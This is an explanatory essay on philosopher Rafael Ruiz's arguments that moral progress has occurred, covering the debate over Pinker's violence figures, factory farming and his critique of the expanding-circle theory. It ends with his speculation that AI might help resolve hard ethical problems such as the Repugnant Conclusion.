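# Rafael Ruiz de Lira on Moral Progress and Whether AI Could Advance Ethics

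## Ruiz's case that history shows moral improvement

Rafael Ruiz de Lira, who publishes as Rafael Ruiz, is a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE). He studies moral progress: whether people and societies become morally better over time, what causes the change, and how to promote it. According to his curriculum vitae, he began his doctorate in 2022, after degrees in Montevideo, London and Barcelona. His argument that moral progress has happened is mostly in three early pieces. The first two are *PhD on Moral Progress* (2023), an annotated bibliography, and *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions* (February 2024). He posted both on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In both posts, he warned that his opinions could change before he finished his thesis. The third is *Moral Progress* (July 2024),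 a short essay for LSE. His first paper in a major journal, *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (July 2026), is about what moral progress consists of.

The idea is much older. Many Enlightenment thinkers believed that history tends towards freedom, and Hegel believed that it does so by a logic no human choice can alter. The world wars and the record of colonial conquest made that confidence look naive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, philosophers who have recently returned to the subject defend the more modest view that progress is possible but local, uneven and without a fixed destination. The philosopher Hanno Sauer adds, in *Trust the Process*, that this revival at first concerned human progress in general, such as better health and less poverty, and only later morality. Ruiz belongs to this revival. He rejects "iron laws" of history and expects relapses, especially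 when people grow poorer or come to see outsiders as a threat.

### Kinds of progress

Ruiz's argument depends on separating moral progress from social progress. In *Seven Philosophical Takes*, moral progress in the narrow sense means deliberate advances in moral thinking, such as working out the concept of a right. Social progress covers improvements that need not result from moral intentions, such as when a society grows richer and its members have less reason to fight over food.

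The LSE essay, five months later, distinguishes social from moral progress slightly differently. It defines social progress as gains in well-being and quality of life, and moral progress as better beliefs, intentions and behaviour. So the forum post classifies changes mainly by their cause, while the essay classifies them by what improved. The two approaches often give the same answer, but not always. If a country gives up a cruel practice only because a new machine has made it unprofitable, that is moral progress by the essay's wording, because behaviour has improved, but social progress by the forum post's, because nobody reasoned their way to the change. This ambiguity matters when Ruiz discusses animals.

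He also separates progress in beliefs from progress in practices. Someone who concludes that eating meat is wrong but keeps eating it has improved only their beliefs. He distinguishes individuals from groups as well. One person can read Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his arguments about animals, and become vegan within a week, while a ban on factory farming could take decades. Laws, customs and fear of punishment can also make people act against their moral convictions, so a society's conduct doesn't simply reflect its members' beliefs.

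### The sceptic who shares liberal values

Ruiz answers three kinds of sceptic. The liberal sceptic agrees that more respect for individual rights would make the world better, but denies that this respect has grown. Ruiz thinks this is a factual mistake. He points to the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the decline of discrimination, and the end of public torture, public executions and foot binding. He argues that these are improvements under every plausible moral theory, so calling them improvements doesn't require a controversial one.

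Ruiz relies on economic data to show social progress. The LSE essay reports that average income rose from $3 to $30 a day over the last 250 years, and to more than $100 a day in the richest countries, with large gains in literacy and education. Yet only 4% of people in the UK thought the world was getting better, according to a survey he cites. He blames the news, which favours dramatic events over gradual ones, and the biases that make dramatic events easier to remember. He also thinks some liberal sceptics are attacking a theory he does not hold, in which progress is constant, inevitable or headed for a final state.

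Rising incomes show that people live better, but not that anyone has become more just. The case for moral improvement therefore has to rest on abolition, suffrage and the rest. A liberal sceptic can reply that humans invented slavery and then got rid of it, so perhaps they have only returned to where they started. Ruiz answers that slavery is very old and that life before states was itself brutal, citing archaeological evidence of tribal warfare and studies of apes. His answer relies on a contested account of early violence, and much of the dispute is about one book.

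### The dispute over Pinker's figures

Ruiz gave top marks in his bibliography to *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined. He thought Pinker was roughly right that violence might have fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level since people began living in nation-states. He also said he had not yet read some critics of Pinker who might change his mind, including Nassim Taleb, a statistician, and Brian Ferguson, who disputes that early societies were extremely violent.

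Taleb's criticism appeared in full in Cirillo and Taleb (2015), *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb gathered 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 dead. Wars vary enormously in size, and the very largest dominate any average, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence about the underlying risk. In their data, conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically strayed from that average by more than a century. Sixty years without such a war could easily happen in a world where nothing had changed. They concluded that the data favour neither a structural change in violence nor its absence. (Elsewhere in the paper they claim to refute the idea of a more peaceful world, which is more than this result can support.)

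They also objected to Pinker's habit of scaling old death tolls to the modern population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, when the world's population was about 240 million. Scaled to a population of 7.2 billion, the toll becomes nearly 400 million, which makes the past look far bloodier than the present. The original estimate may also be ten times too high. Scaling still has some merit, since it approximates the chance that a person alive at the time would die in the war.

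Pinker had already answered an early draft of Taleb's argument in 2012. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he wrote that the "long peace" among great powers since 1945 was a description of the past, not a forecast. He also pointed to other changes, including shorter military service and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened that last example. His better argument was that his book covers more than war. Slavery, torture and domestic violence do not follow the statistics of world wars, and nobody expects slave auctions to return suddenly and unpredictably.

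The statistical question stayed open. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset counted 10 large wars between states from 1914 to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, then tested whether an unchanging process could produce such a lull. He found no evidence of a change, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), by Fagan, Knight and colleagues. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat had replied to Cirillo and Taleb that nobody can rule out a change after the Second World War without directly comparing the years just before and just after it. Fagan and colleagues looked for changes with an algorithm that divides a series of battle deaths wherever its statistical properties shift, and applies a penalty for each extra division. It found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. This supports Pinker and Spagat on the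 narrow point that something changed at mid-century, but it does not establish a decline over many centuries, because the same dates would fit an exceptionally violent forty years between calmer periods.

These criticisms damage Ruiz's case less than one might expect. Spagat has said in a talk that much of Pinker's book would hold up even if its thesis about war were wrong, and Ruiz relies on the parts that would hold up. His list of moral improvements includes abolition and the end of public torture but no figures on battle deaths. Ferguson's criticism is a bigger problem for Ruiz, because the reply to the "back to the start" objection assumes that early societies were violent, and Ruiz endorsed that picture before reading the case against it.

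### The sceptic who rejects liberal values

An illiberal sceptic, such as a reactionary, can agree that slavery ended and women gained the vote, but regard some of that as decline. Ruiz admits that he has not written much about why this sceptic is wrong, but he offers a short argument against perfectionism, the view that there is an objectively good way to live and that politics should promote it. He says that perfectionist views go too far in imposing one conception of the good life, and that nearly all English-language political philosophy in the tradition of John Rawls rejects them.

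This is the weakest of his three answers. Rawls's followers reject perfectionism, but that gives no one outside their school a reason to reject it. The target is also wrong, or at least too broad. Some perfectionists are liberals (Joseph Raz thought that personal autonomy was part of the good life), and the communitarian critics Ruiz mentions, such as Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor, do not want slavery back. Ruiz needs to answer the illiberal sceptic, who believes that hierarchy, purity or obedience matters more than equal rights. When criticising another philosopher in his bibliography, he himself remarks that most moral codes in history have valued respect for elders, tradition and authority, and that these could matter more than suffering. If so, much of humanity has shared the sceptic's view, and Ruiz assumes what the sceptic denies when he claims that all "plausible" moral views approve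 of abolition and suffrage.

Ruiz acknowledges that a theory that ranks some values above others can also be dangerous. Colonial powers justified conquest as a way of bringing civilisation to "barbarians", and he fears that theories of progress could serve supremacists again. He still wants to be able to say that Nazi beliefs were morally bad, but he thinks that comparing whole societies across every part of morality is much harder than people suppose. He insists that judging a practice better gives no one permission to impose it, and he favours a strong presumption against armed foreign intervention. He also worries that most of what scholars learn about how good social movements succeed would help bad ones just as well.

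These precautions deal with misuse, but postcolonial critics also object to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Aníbal Quijano's argument that Europe built its modernity partly on the unpaid labour of colonised and enslaved people, and Amy Allen's proposal that progress should begin with unlearning one's own historical point of view. Neither argument shows that abolition was not an improvement, but they suggest that a curve of average income starting 250 years ago leaves out much about whose unpaid labour contributed to the early growth. Allen's book was on Ruiz's list of works still to read in 2023, and his 2024 pieces do not address this part of the criticism.

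### The sceptic about moral truth

The metaethical sceptic objects to calling the improvement "moral". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Constructivists hold that a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement makes moral claims correct, without independent moral facts. Error theorists hold that moral claims aim at truth but are all false. On that view, it is hard to see how history could contain moral progress, since there is no moral standard to approach.

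Some philosophers answer this sceptic by defending moral realism. Michael Huemer, for example, argues that the truth of liberal values best explains the worldwide drift towards them. Ruiz instead wants a theory that people can accept without believing in moral facts. He admires the pragmatist Philip Kitcher, who sees progress as getting away from identifiable problems. Ruiz compares moral inquiry to driving with headlights, which show the next stretch of road but not the destination.

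Ruiz replies to error theorists that if they care about human welfare, they should call an increase in it moral progress. Error theorists usually do care about welfare in their daily lives, so they can accept this claim without accepting any moral facts.

A sceptic about moral progress has to concede little here. The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees that ending slavery may have improved well-being or stability, but he calls such gains "extramoral" and maintains that describing them as moral progress is an illusion. He and Ruiz could agree about everything that happened and disagree only about whether to call it moral progress. Ruiz's conditional claim also fits badly with his own terms, in which a gain in welfare is social progress and counts as moral progress only if beliefs, intentions or conduct have improved too. He concedes that the claim gives no reason to someone who values suffering,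 but he sets that person aside because he thinks anyone who considers creating pain good has to argue for that view.

The verdict on modern history may depend more on whose welfare counts than on anything else, yet Ruiz says that the error theorist may care about human welfare "or the welfare of all sentient beings", as though the choice hardly mattered.

### Factory farming

As humans have gained power, they have also become able to do more harm, and the harm may have grown faster than the good. Ruiz discusses this objection in *Seven Philosophical Takes* and credits a reader, Arturo Macías, with helping him make it explicit. He writes that humans kill 56 billion animals a year for food, and that factory farming alone might mean humans do more harm than good, probably even if harm to animals is discounted 1,000 to 1.

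If an animal's death counts for a thousandth of a person's, killing 56 billion animals a year is as bad as killing 56 million people. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that about 73 million people died in the whole Second World War. Ruiz's figure of 56 billion is also out of date. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered each year, excluding fish, which at the same discount is equivalent to more than 80 million human deaths.

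The result depends on the discount, which Ruiz does not defend. At a million to one, his 56 billion animals would equal 56,000 people. Macías doubted that even birds are sentient, and most of the land animals killed are chickens, though he thought the farming of large vertebrates might be enough to cancel human progress. Ruiz worries mainly about suffering, and counting deaths is a crude way to measure it, because an animal that spends its life in a cage suffers long before slaughter. Showing that harm exceeds good would also require measuring the gains in human life on the same scale, which Ruiz does not try to do.

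He concedes the point anyway, writing, "I don't really have a counterargument." His one qualification is that people's moral behaviour towards animals has probably not changed. They kill animals as they always have, but technology has multiplied the scale. In a reply to Macías, he says people gained more power without becoming crueller in their intentions. He therefore classes factory farming as social regress, not moral regress in the narrow sense.

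That rescues part of his thesis. If moral progress is about beliefs and intentions, then a growing number of slaughtered animals does not show that people have become morally worse, just as a deadlier rifle does not show that soldiers have become more hateful. In Ruiz's terms, beliefs may even have improved while practice has not. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, but most still buy its products.

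But the distinction also excludes some evidence for moral progress. If harms multiplied by technology don't count against it, benefits produced by technology can't count in its favour. The income figures therefore no longer support the moral case, and neither does any fall in violence that came from trade or stronger states. The LSE essay's definition is also a problem, because it includes behaviour. People designed the cages that hens are kept in, and people who know about the cages still buy the eggs, so the practice is more than the old killing of chickens on a larger scale.

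Ruiz's case also depends partly on how he defines moral progress. In *Moral Progress – Criteria and Examples*, the philosopher Christoph Lumer draws a distinction much like Ruiz's, between the improvement of moral systems and action and the improvement of the world by moral criteria, which he calls "mundane moral progress". A world that became much worse for animals would have regressed morally in this mundane sense, whatever anyone intended. Ruiz can decline to use the term that way, but this doesn't make the animals better off, and as a self-described utilitarian he should care more about what happens to them than about how it is classified.

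So his claim that people have corrected some grave moral errors holds despite the objection. The LSE essay's larger claim, that social progress is occurring too, holds for humans but may well fail if animals are counted. The essay lists the growing number of factory-farmed animals among its caveats. According to the essay, most moral progress is still to come, and its first example is the end of factory farming.

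## Why the expanding circle is only part of moral progress

Giving moral consideration to neglected beings such as farmed animals is also the next step in the best-known theory of moral progress, the expanding circle theory. According to this theory, moral progress consists mainly in extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. People care first about themselves and their families, then about their tribe or nation, then about foreigners and other races, and perhaps eventually about animals. Peter Singer, who took the phrase from the nineteenth-century historian William Lecky, argued in his book *The Expanding Circle* that the process should stop only when the circle includes every being whose welfare people's actions can affect.

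Ruiz published his criticism of the theory on 17 July 2026, in a paper adapted from half a chapter of his thesis. In a summary posted on his blog that day, he calls the expanding circle historically very important but seriously incomplete, and says it overshadows other kinds of moral improvement. He objects that the theory does too little to explain how much each being inside the circle counts, and that much moral progress does not involve who is inside it.

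### Width and depth

Ruiz calls the range of beings that count the circle's "width", and the weight their interests receive its "depth". Two people can draw circles of the same width and still disagree about how to treat almost everyone in them. Singer holds that comparable interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. His circle is equally deep everywhere, so Ruiz calls it a "moral cylinder". Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, defends a hierarchy in which some beings count for more than others. Ruiz pictures this as a "moral cone", in which everyone may count but their weight falls with distance from oneself. Ruiz thinks most ordinary people hold this kind of view.

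Some invented weights show how far apart the two views can be:

| | Self | Relative | Compatriot | Foreigner | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Suppose a practice benefits the self by 1 unit and harms the pig by 10. On the cylinder, the harm outweighs the benefit by 10 to 1, so the practice is wrong. On the cone, the pig has a weight of 0.05, so the harm counts as only 0.5 and the practice is allowed, even though both views include the pig. If the victim were a foreigner, the harm would count as 3, and the same practice would be wrong on the cone. If people came to give the pig a weight of 0.15, the harm to it would count as 1.5, and the original practice would be wrong on the cone too, even though nobody new had entered the circle.

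Ruiz thinks that much historical progress involved greater depth, meaning that people gave more weight to interests they had already counted to some degree. For example, few societies treated women as having no moral standing, like rocks. Most societies gave women's interests some weight, but too little, and improved by giving them more.

Convergence Analysis' forum post *Moral circles* (2020) complicates the idea of depth by giving three reasons why someone might care less about one being than another: it may have a smaller capacity for welfare, its welfare may matter less, or it may be less likely to matter at all. Singer and Kagan disagree only about whether one being's welfare can matter less than another's. A follower of Singer could still care less about ants because they think an ant feels much less than a cow, or less about digital minds because they think these have only a 25% chance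 of mattering. Their concern would look like a cone to an observer, even though they don't discount anyone's interests.

Ruiz's cone also combines Kagan's view with ordinary favouritism. Kagan ranks beings by their mental capacities, so his view doesn't rank compatriots above foreigners, who have the same capacities. A parent can put their own child first without thinking the neighbour's child matters less. Ruiz objects that the expanding circle merges two questions, but his concept of "depth" merges several more.

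He adds that people have sometimes given a negative weight to beings such as plagues of insects and enemy soldiers, so that harming them counts as good. If a locust had a weight of −0.1, ten units of harm to it would count as one unit of good. Insects are a doubtful example, because a farmer who kills locusts to save a crop may think they count for nothing. Enemy soldiers fit better, since people sometimes cheer an enemy's death even when it brings them no advantage. Raising a being's weight from negative to zero would be an improvement, even though it would still be outside the circle.

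### What the circle leaves out

Ruiz considers the theory's narrowness the more damaging problem, partly because the circle sometimes ought to shrink. People can extend moral concern to things that have no welfare or interests, and he thinks that giving less weight to ancestors, sacred objects, tribes or nations can be progress. He credits the point to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who suggests in *The Narrowing Circle* that what looks like progress may be a series of shifts in which some groups gain concern and others lose it. Grue_Slinky's forum post *The moral circle is not a circle* (2019) lists gods, dead ancestors, certain sacred animals and human embryos among those that have lost it. Gwern used such cases to question how much progress there has been, whereas Ruiz uses them to argue that some of the losses were themselves progress. Embryos are a hard case, because people who disagree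 about abortion often disagree about whether embryos ever belonged in the circle. Knowing whether the circle grew or shrank is therefore not enough to tell whether the change was an improvement.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell had already argued that withdrawing moral standing from sacred artefacts or mountains can be progress, at least when respecting that standing places unacceptable burdens on beings that do matter. They added that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one.

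That asymmetry supports another item on Ruiz's list, "anticipatory moral governance". He argues that some beings may need provisional protection before anyone is certain of their moral status and before large-scale harm occurs. He mentions future generations, invertebrates, other animals whose sentience is uncertain, and "possibly digital minds". This proposal is in tension with his point about contraction, since some of the protected beings may turn out to have no interests. It is also the item closest to the theory he criticises, because protecting a being in case it matters is a cautious way of including it.

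Other changes concern which actions people judge to be wrong. People once wrongly condemned homosexuality and interracial relationships, and wrongly treated casual sexual harassment and sweatshop labour as morally neutral. Philosophers call correcting the first kind of mistake demoralization and correcting the second moralization. A defender of the expanding circle could redescribe some of Ruiz's examples as expansions of the circle. The acceptance of homosexuality, for instance, may have come partly from giving gay people's interests more weight. The acceptance of lending money at interest, which Buchanan and Powell count as demoralization, is harder to redescribe this way because lenders and borrowers were already inside the circle.

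Societies can also develop better moral concepts. Ruiz mentions fuller understandings of autonomy and consent, a move from purely retributive justice towards restorative justice, and a clearer sense of which good acts are duties and which go beyond duty. A new concept can help people recognise an old wrong. The term "sexual harassment" allowed victims to explain what others had done to them, and made it easier to organise against such treatment. But Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts are only intellectual progress unless they lead to better conduct, motives or character. Ruiz can disagree, because his narrow sense of moral progress includes better beliefs.

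Ruiz treats distinguishing moral patients from moral agents as its own type of moral progress. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can be held responsible for what it does. A moral agent is capable of culpable wrongdoing. European courts once put pigs on trial for killing children. Ending these trials was an improvement even if pigs gained no moral weight, because the courts' mistake was about blame. Ruiz's other example is the reduced responsibility of some people with severe mental disorders.

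More controversially, Ruiz counts it as progress when societies put less weight on honour, purity, sanctity and tradition, and more on harm, freedom and self-expression. The illiberal sceptic rejects this ranking. His claim that attention can move from minor wrongs to much larger neglected ones is easier to defend. A value can also improve without losing importance. Buchanan and Powell describe how an idea of honour that demanded chastity from women and violence from insulted men gave way to one based on integrity and dignity.

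Better methods of moral reflection help people find errors they would otherwise miss. Ruiz suggests wider democratic participation, which can expose the blind spots of dominant groups, and "experiments in living", which test new ways of organising institutions and relationships before the rest of society adopts them. Buchanan and Powell illustrate such a blind spot with a letter quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville. The writer, an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France and an affectionate grandmother, mentioned that the authorities had broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen other protesters. She thought this set a fine example. The victims were her neighbours, but they could not argue with her as equals. Inequality can also protect false beliefs by making them seem true. If a society denies women an education, few women will be educated, and many people will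 take this as proof that women are less rational.

Finally, institutions can make good conduct reliable without requiring heroism. An employee who reports fraud needs less courage if the law protects whistleblowers, and anti-discrimination laws work even when the people subject to them aren't especially virtuous. *Moral progress: Recent developments* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes a related, earlier proposal by Sauer that societies design institutions to work around people's limited concern for outsiders, or even make use of it. Markets, for example, lead strangers across the world to cooperate, although many of them are only trying to make money.

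Buchanan and Powell, like Ruiz, have a narrow sense of moral progress, which they reserve for changes that use or improve people's moral capacities. In 212, the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free men throughout the empire. This widened the circle of citizens, but some historians think he did it to get more taxpayers and soldiers, so it may not count as moral progress in this sense. Anti-discrimination laws can count if the people who campaigned for them acted from moral conviction, even if some employers obey them only because they fear a lawsuit.

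### The dilemma and the best reply to it

Ruiz argues that defenders of the expanding circle can't solve this problem by broadening the term to cover all these changes. If "expanding the circle" means giving moral standing to beings that previously lacked it, the theory omits most of his list. If it covers the whole list, it is only another name for moral progress, and no longer explains how these changes happen or what they have in common.

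A defender of Singer could reply that he never meant to describe all moral progress, and Buchanan and Powell allow that he may have been agnostic about its other forms. That would clear Singer of error, but it would also concede Ruiz's main point. Sauer and colleagues do attribute the stronger view to Singer, describing him as the most influential contemporary philosopher to judge progress solely by whether a change expands the circle.

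A better reply came from a commenter on *The moral circle is not a circle*, who suggested that expanding the circle could mean moving towards equal consideration of everyone's interests, where only sentient beings have interests. On this definition, the circle doesn't shrink when people neglect gods and mountains, because these have no interests to consider. The definition covers how much weight interests get as well as whose interests count, so giving women's interests their full weight is also expansion. Whistleblower laws and provisional protections are then ways to put the principle into practice. The theory also makes a substantive claim, that a society hasn't progressed if it becomes purer or more pious without benefiting anyone.

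This reply escapes the dilemma as Ruiz states it, but it has trouble explaining moral progress that comes from changing beliefs about what is good for people. Some opponents of lending at interest thought they were protecting poor borrowers. They could give those borrowers' interests full weight and still be mistaken about what would help them. Correcting that mistake improves morality without making anyone consider interests more equally.

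The defender could broaden the principle again to say that progress is whatever better serves everyone's interests, counted equally. That is a substantive theory, but it is essentially utilitarianism, and the image of a circle adds little to it. Ruiz's dilemma is therefore a good objection to the metaphor, but it doesn't rule out a single principle underlying moral progress, which Ruiz, as a utilitarian, might even accept.

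### What is new, and what holds the list together

Most of Ruiz's points have precedents. Buchanan and Powell listed ten types of moral progress, including better concepts, better reasoning, moralization and demoralization. They argued that Singer would be mistaken to equate moral progress with expansion, partly because contraction can also be progress. They also distinguished moral standing, which a being has if it matters in its own right, from moral status, which can be higher or lower, a distinction close to the one between width and depth. Ruiz's complaint about stretching the metaphor resembles their criticism of the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who saw moral progress mainly as the development of better concepts. They replied that treating every other type of progress as conceptual improvement would stretch the notion of a concept unacceptably.

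Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), published in the same journal as Ruiz's paper, already had the subtitle "Moral Progress Beyond the Expanding Circle". Forum writers had noticed similar problems. Grue_Slinky described the circle as a fuzzy gradient that does not expand evenly, and *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* raised the question of whether attitudes or behaviour determine who is inside, since someone can believe pigs count but still eat bacon.

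Ruiz's main contribution is to combine these objections into a clear dilemma. His most distinctive addition is negative moral weight, which appears in neither Buchanan and Powell's typology nor the forum posts. His complaint about lopsided attention is also fair. Although Buchanan and Powell are pluralists, they devote most of their book to inclusion, which they think may be the most important type of moral progress. Sauer and colleagues observed in 2021 that discussions of whether progress can continue had largely ignored the other types.

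His pluralism is less complete as a theory. He faults the stretched version of the expanding circle for failing to explain what its cases have in common, but his summary doesn't explain this for his own cases either. Buchanan and Powell admit the same gap in their account and doubt that anyone needs to fill it, because morality may have no single foundation. That is reasonable, and a pluralist has less to explain than someone who claims that all progress is of one kind. But a pluralist still needs some way to decide what counts as moral progress. Without one, Ruiz would have no principled reason to reject a traditionalist's claim that recovering purity or obedience counts too.

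One possible common element comes from *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (2024), which attributes the growth of the moral circle to people's ability to judge which differences are morally relevant. The same ability might explain some demoralization. Someone who realises that race is irrelevant to whether a person counts morally may also realise that it is irrelevant to whom that person may marry. It is harder to see how this ability would explain the value of whistleblower laws.

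Ruiz's types can also conflict. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in keeping with how local Māori regard it. This gave weight to the views of people whom the state had long ignored, which Ruiz could count as a better method of reflection. But a river has no welfare, so he could also count the recognition as overextended concern. Buchanan and Powell accept that some changes may be impossible to compare. They judge only particular changes and do not claim that the world as a whole has become morally better. Ruiz gives no rule for such cases in his summary. In his 2023 bibliography, *PhD on Moral Progress*, he called a substantive account of what makes a change progressive the philosophical core of his project, and said it was not ready. He expects to publish more papers from the thesis in 2026 or 2027.

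## Whether AI could take ethics further than people have

Ruiz's list of types of moral progress doesn't settle what to do when those types conflict. In *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions*, he had predicted that ethical dilemmas would eventually become so complicated that only AI ethicists, or philosophers working with AI, could solve them. The prediction is one sentence in a long post, and he expanded on it in a few replies to a reader.

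In 2023, a reader of *PhD on Moral Progress* asked Ruiz about designing AI systems that keep improving morally. He answered that AI was outside the scope of his project and his expertise, and that he had no "new insights regarding AI alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In another reply he called himself a "layman on AI". He made the prediction after these replies, and it concerns ethics more than engineering, but it is still a philosopher's guess about a technology he doesn't study.

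### The argument from simple reforms

The prediction concludes an argument about the history of ethics, which has four steps:

1. Most of the celebrated moral reforms rest on one simple argument. A and B deserve equal treatment unless they differ in a morally relevant way; they don't; so they deserve equal treatment.
2. Reform took so long because people were indifferent to outsiders, profited from mistreating them and believed false things about them. Technology and wealth did much of the work of changing this.
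3. Once people have picked this "low-hanging ethical fruit", the problems left will be harder. They include population ethics, duties to wild animals and the moral status of digital minds.
4. Ethics will therefore need AI to run through huge numbers of variations on a thought experiment and test principles for consistency.

Ruiz applies the first step to slavery, women's rights, the treatment of foreigners, animal welfare and concern for future generations. The last is the most disputed, and he admits that his claim about it is strong. He argues that a person's date of birth is as morally arbitrary as their birthplace, so future people's welfare should be discounted only for uncertainty.

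Ruiz's account of the delay starts with what Philip Kitcher calls "altruism failures", in which people never consider someone else's position. When Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Thomas Taylor mocked it with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which argued that animals might as well have rights too. Slaveowners and men also benefited from the existing order. When critics challenged them, they claimed that black people and women were less intelligent and presented this prejudice as science, until the evidence against it piled up. Growing wealth made some moral dilemmas less pressing, since a society with plenty of food doesn't have to decide who goes without. Ruiz suggests that this may be why so many reforms came after the Industrial Revolution. In a reply, he adds that technology has caused more moral progress and regress than ideology has.

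The first step makes past ethics look easier than it was. The argument has a trivial form, but showing that A and B don't differ in a relevant way can take real philosophy. Peter Singer, for example, argued that animals' lack of rationality doesn't justify ignoring their suffering, because some severely disabled people are no more rational than some animals, yet their suffering plainly counts. Ruiz's own 2026 paper also lists improvements that the simple argument doesn't cover, such as better concepts of consent and the end of criminal trials for pigs. If those were major advances, the contrast between an easy past and a difficult future is weaker than he suggested in 2024.

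### The Repugnant Conclusion

Ruiz gives one example of a conclusion that may seem absurd and still be right. The Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit named, is a puzzle in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose that a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero, and compare three worlds:

| World | Population and welfare | Total welfare |
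|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion |
| B | 10 billion people at 101, and 1,990 billion at 1 | 3,000 billion |
| Z | 2,000 billion people at 2 | 4,000 billion |

B seems better than A, because the original people are slightly better off and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and no inequality. So Z should be better than A, even though everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. Most people find that hard to accept. Four principles clash here:

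- Benefiting everyone who exists and adding people with worthwhile lives makes a world better.
- For a population of a given size, more welfare and more equality make a world better.
- If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
- A is better than Z.

Anyone who wants a consistent view has to give up at least one of these principles. Those who judge a world by total welfare give up the last. As *Eigenism* (2026) notes, on this view doubling the population doubles the value, so enough barely happy people can outweigh any number of flourishing ones. Those who judge by average welfare give up the first, since the average falls from 100 in A to 1.5 in B. The average view also prefers adding 10 million tormented people at −100 to world A over adding 10 billion people with decent lives at 50, because the first lowers the average only to 99.8 while the second lowers it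 to 75. This result is known as the Sadistic Conclusion. The economics paper *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) is part of a long search for a theory that implies neither conclusion, and it appeared 25 years after Gustaf Arrhenius published an impossibility theorem in this field.

A machine could confirm that the four principles are inconsistent. It could also change the numbers millions of times, work out which principle each theory gives up and find the worst case each theory implies. *Eigenism* offers a way out by making the value of newcomers depend on their distinctive connections to the existing community, so that the total value of barely happy strangers never exceeds a ceiling, however many there are. A machine can verify that the ceiling follows from the formula, but it can't establish by calculation whether a stranger's happiness should count for less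 because they lack such connections.

The example is also an odd choice given Ruiz's own views. In 2023 he joked that Bentham had already figured ethics out, and that he couldn't publish three-line papers saying that total utilitarianism is right. If he meant it, he already accepts that Z is better than A and doesn't need AI to tell him. AI could still give other people reasons to agree, but each reason would depend on some principle that they could reject instead of accepting the conclusion.

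### Whether harder philosophy matters

A commenter asked Ruiz where he had argued that moral philosophy would matter more in future. Ruiz cited population ethics, infinite ethics and the endless possible variations on the trolley problem, which suggested to him that moral philosophy might need a "more systematic, perhaps computerized approach". He admitted that he couldn't point to anything very concrete. He also softened his claim in the post that only AI, or people working with it, could solve these problems, saying instead that most conceptual progress would probably happen with AI's assistance.

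The commenter replied that this showed only that philosophers were inventing harder problems, and that solving them might not matter for practical progress. Simple arguments might still be enough, or social change might remain the main cause of improvement, as Ruiz thought it had been in the past.

Ruiz agreed, "at least until this point of time". He answered that once societies have achieved easy reforms such as abolition, universal suffrage and universal education, more effort on difficult philosophy will look comparatively worthwhile. He guessed that people in 2100 might want to start acting on its conclusions.

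But the easy reforms haven't run out. On Ruiz's account, the case against factory farming is the same simple argument, and the obstacles are indifference and self-interest. A cleverer argument would not remove either. His reply works better for digital minds, because people may have to decide how to treat them long before they solve the easier problems. The simple argument doesn't help much there, since nobody knows whether such minds would feel anything.

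### Sorting good moral systems from bad

Ruiz expects people to find many AI-made moral systems ridiculous. He thinks some will be ridiculous, while others will only seem so to people too attached to the intuitions that biology and culture gave them. He doesn't know whether AI or human philosophers will determine which are which.

This is a serious gap, because people can react the same way to a bad theory and to a good theory that offends their prejudices. If that reaction always counts against a theory, AI could never correct a moral error that nearly everyone shares. But ignoring it entirely would leave little except consistency to test a theory against, and a fanatic's views can also be consistent.

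Mathematicians have a better test because they can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Lean doesn't check the axioms, but mathematicians largely agree on those. Moral philosophers don't agree on theirs. Lean could confirm that the four principles about population are inconsistent, but it couldn't show which one is false.

What it would mean for AI to "discover" something in ethics also depends on what morality is. If moral realism is true, an AI could find a moral truth that every human rejects, but people would have no independent way to tell that it was true. If constructivism is true, discovery means following the right procedure of reasoning or agreement. An AI could simulate that procedure faster than people could perform it, but philosophers would still disagree about which procedure is right. If the procedure requires people's actual agreement, the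 AI could only make proposals.

The procedure's result also depends on the values it starts from. *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition for status can push values to extremes, and that the people involved experience this as moral progress. Its example is filial piety in China, which grew until people held up as a model someone who had cut off their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. If the procedure starts from such values, making them more coherent could entrench them.

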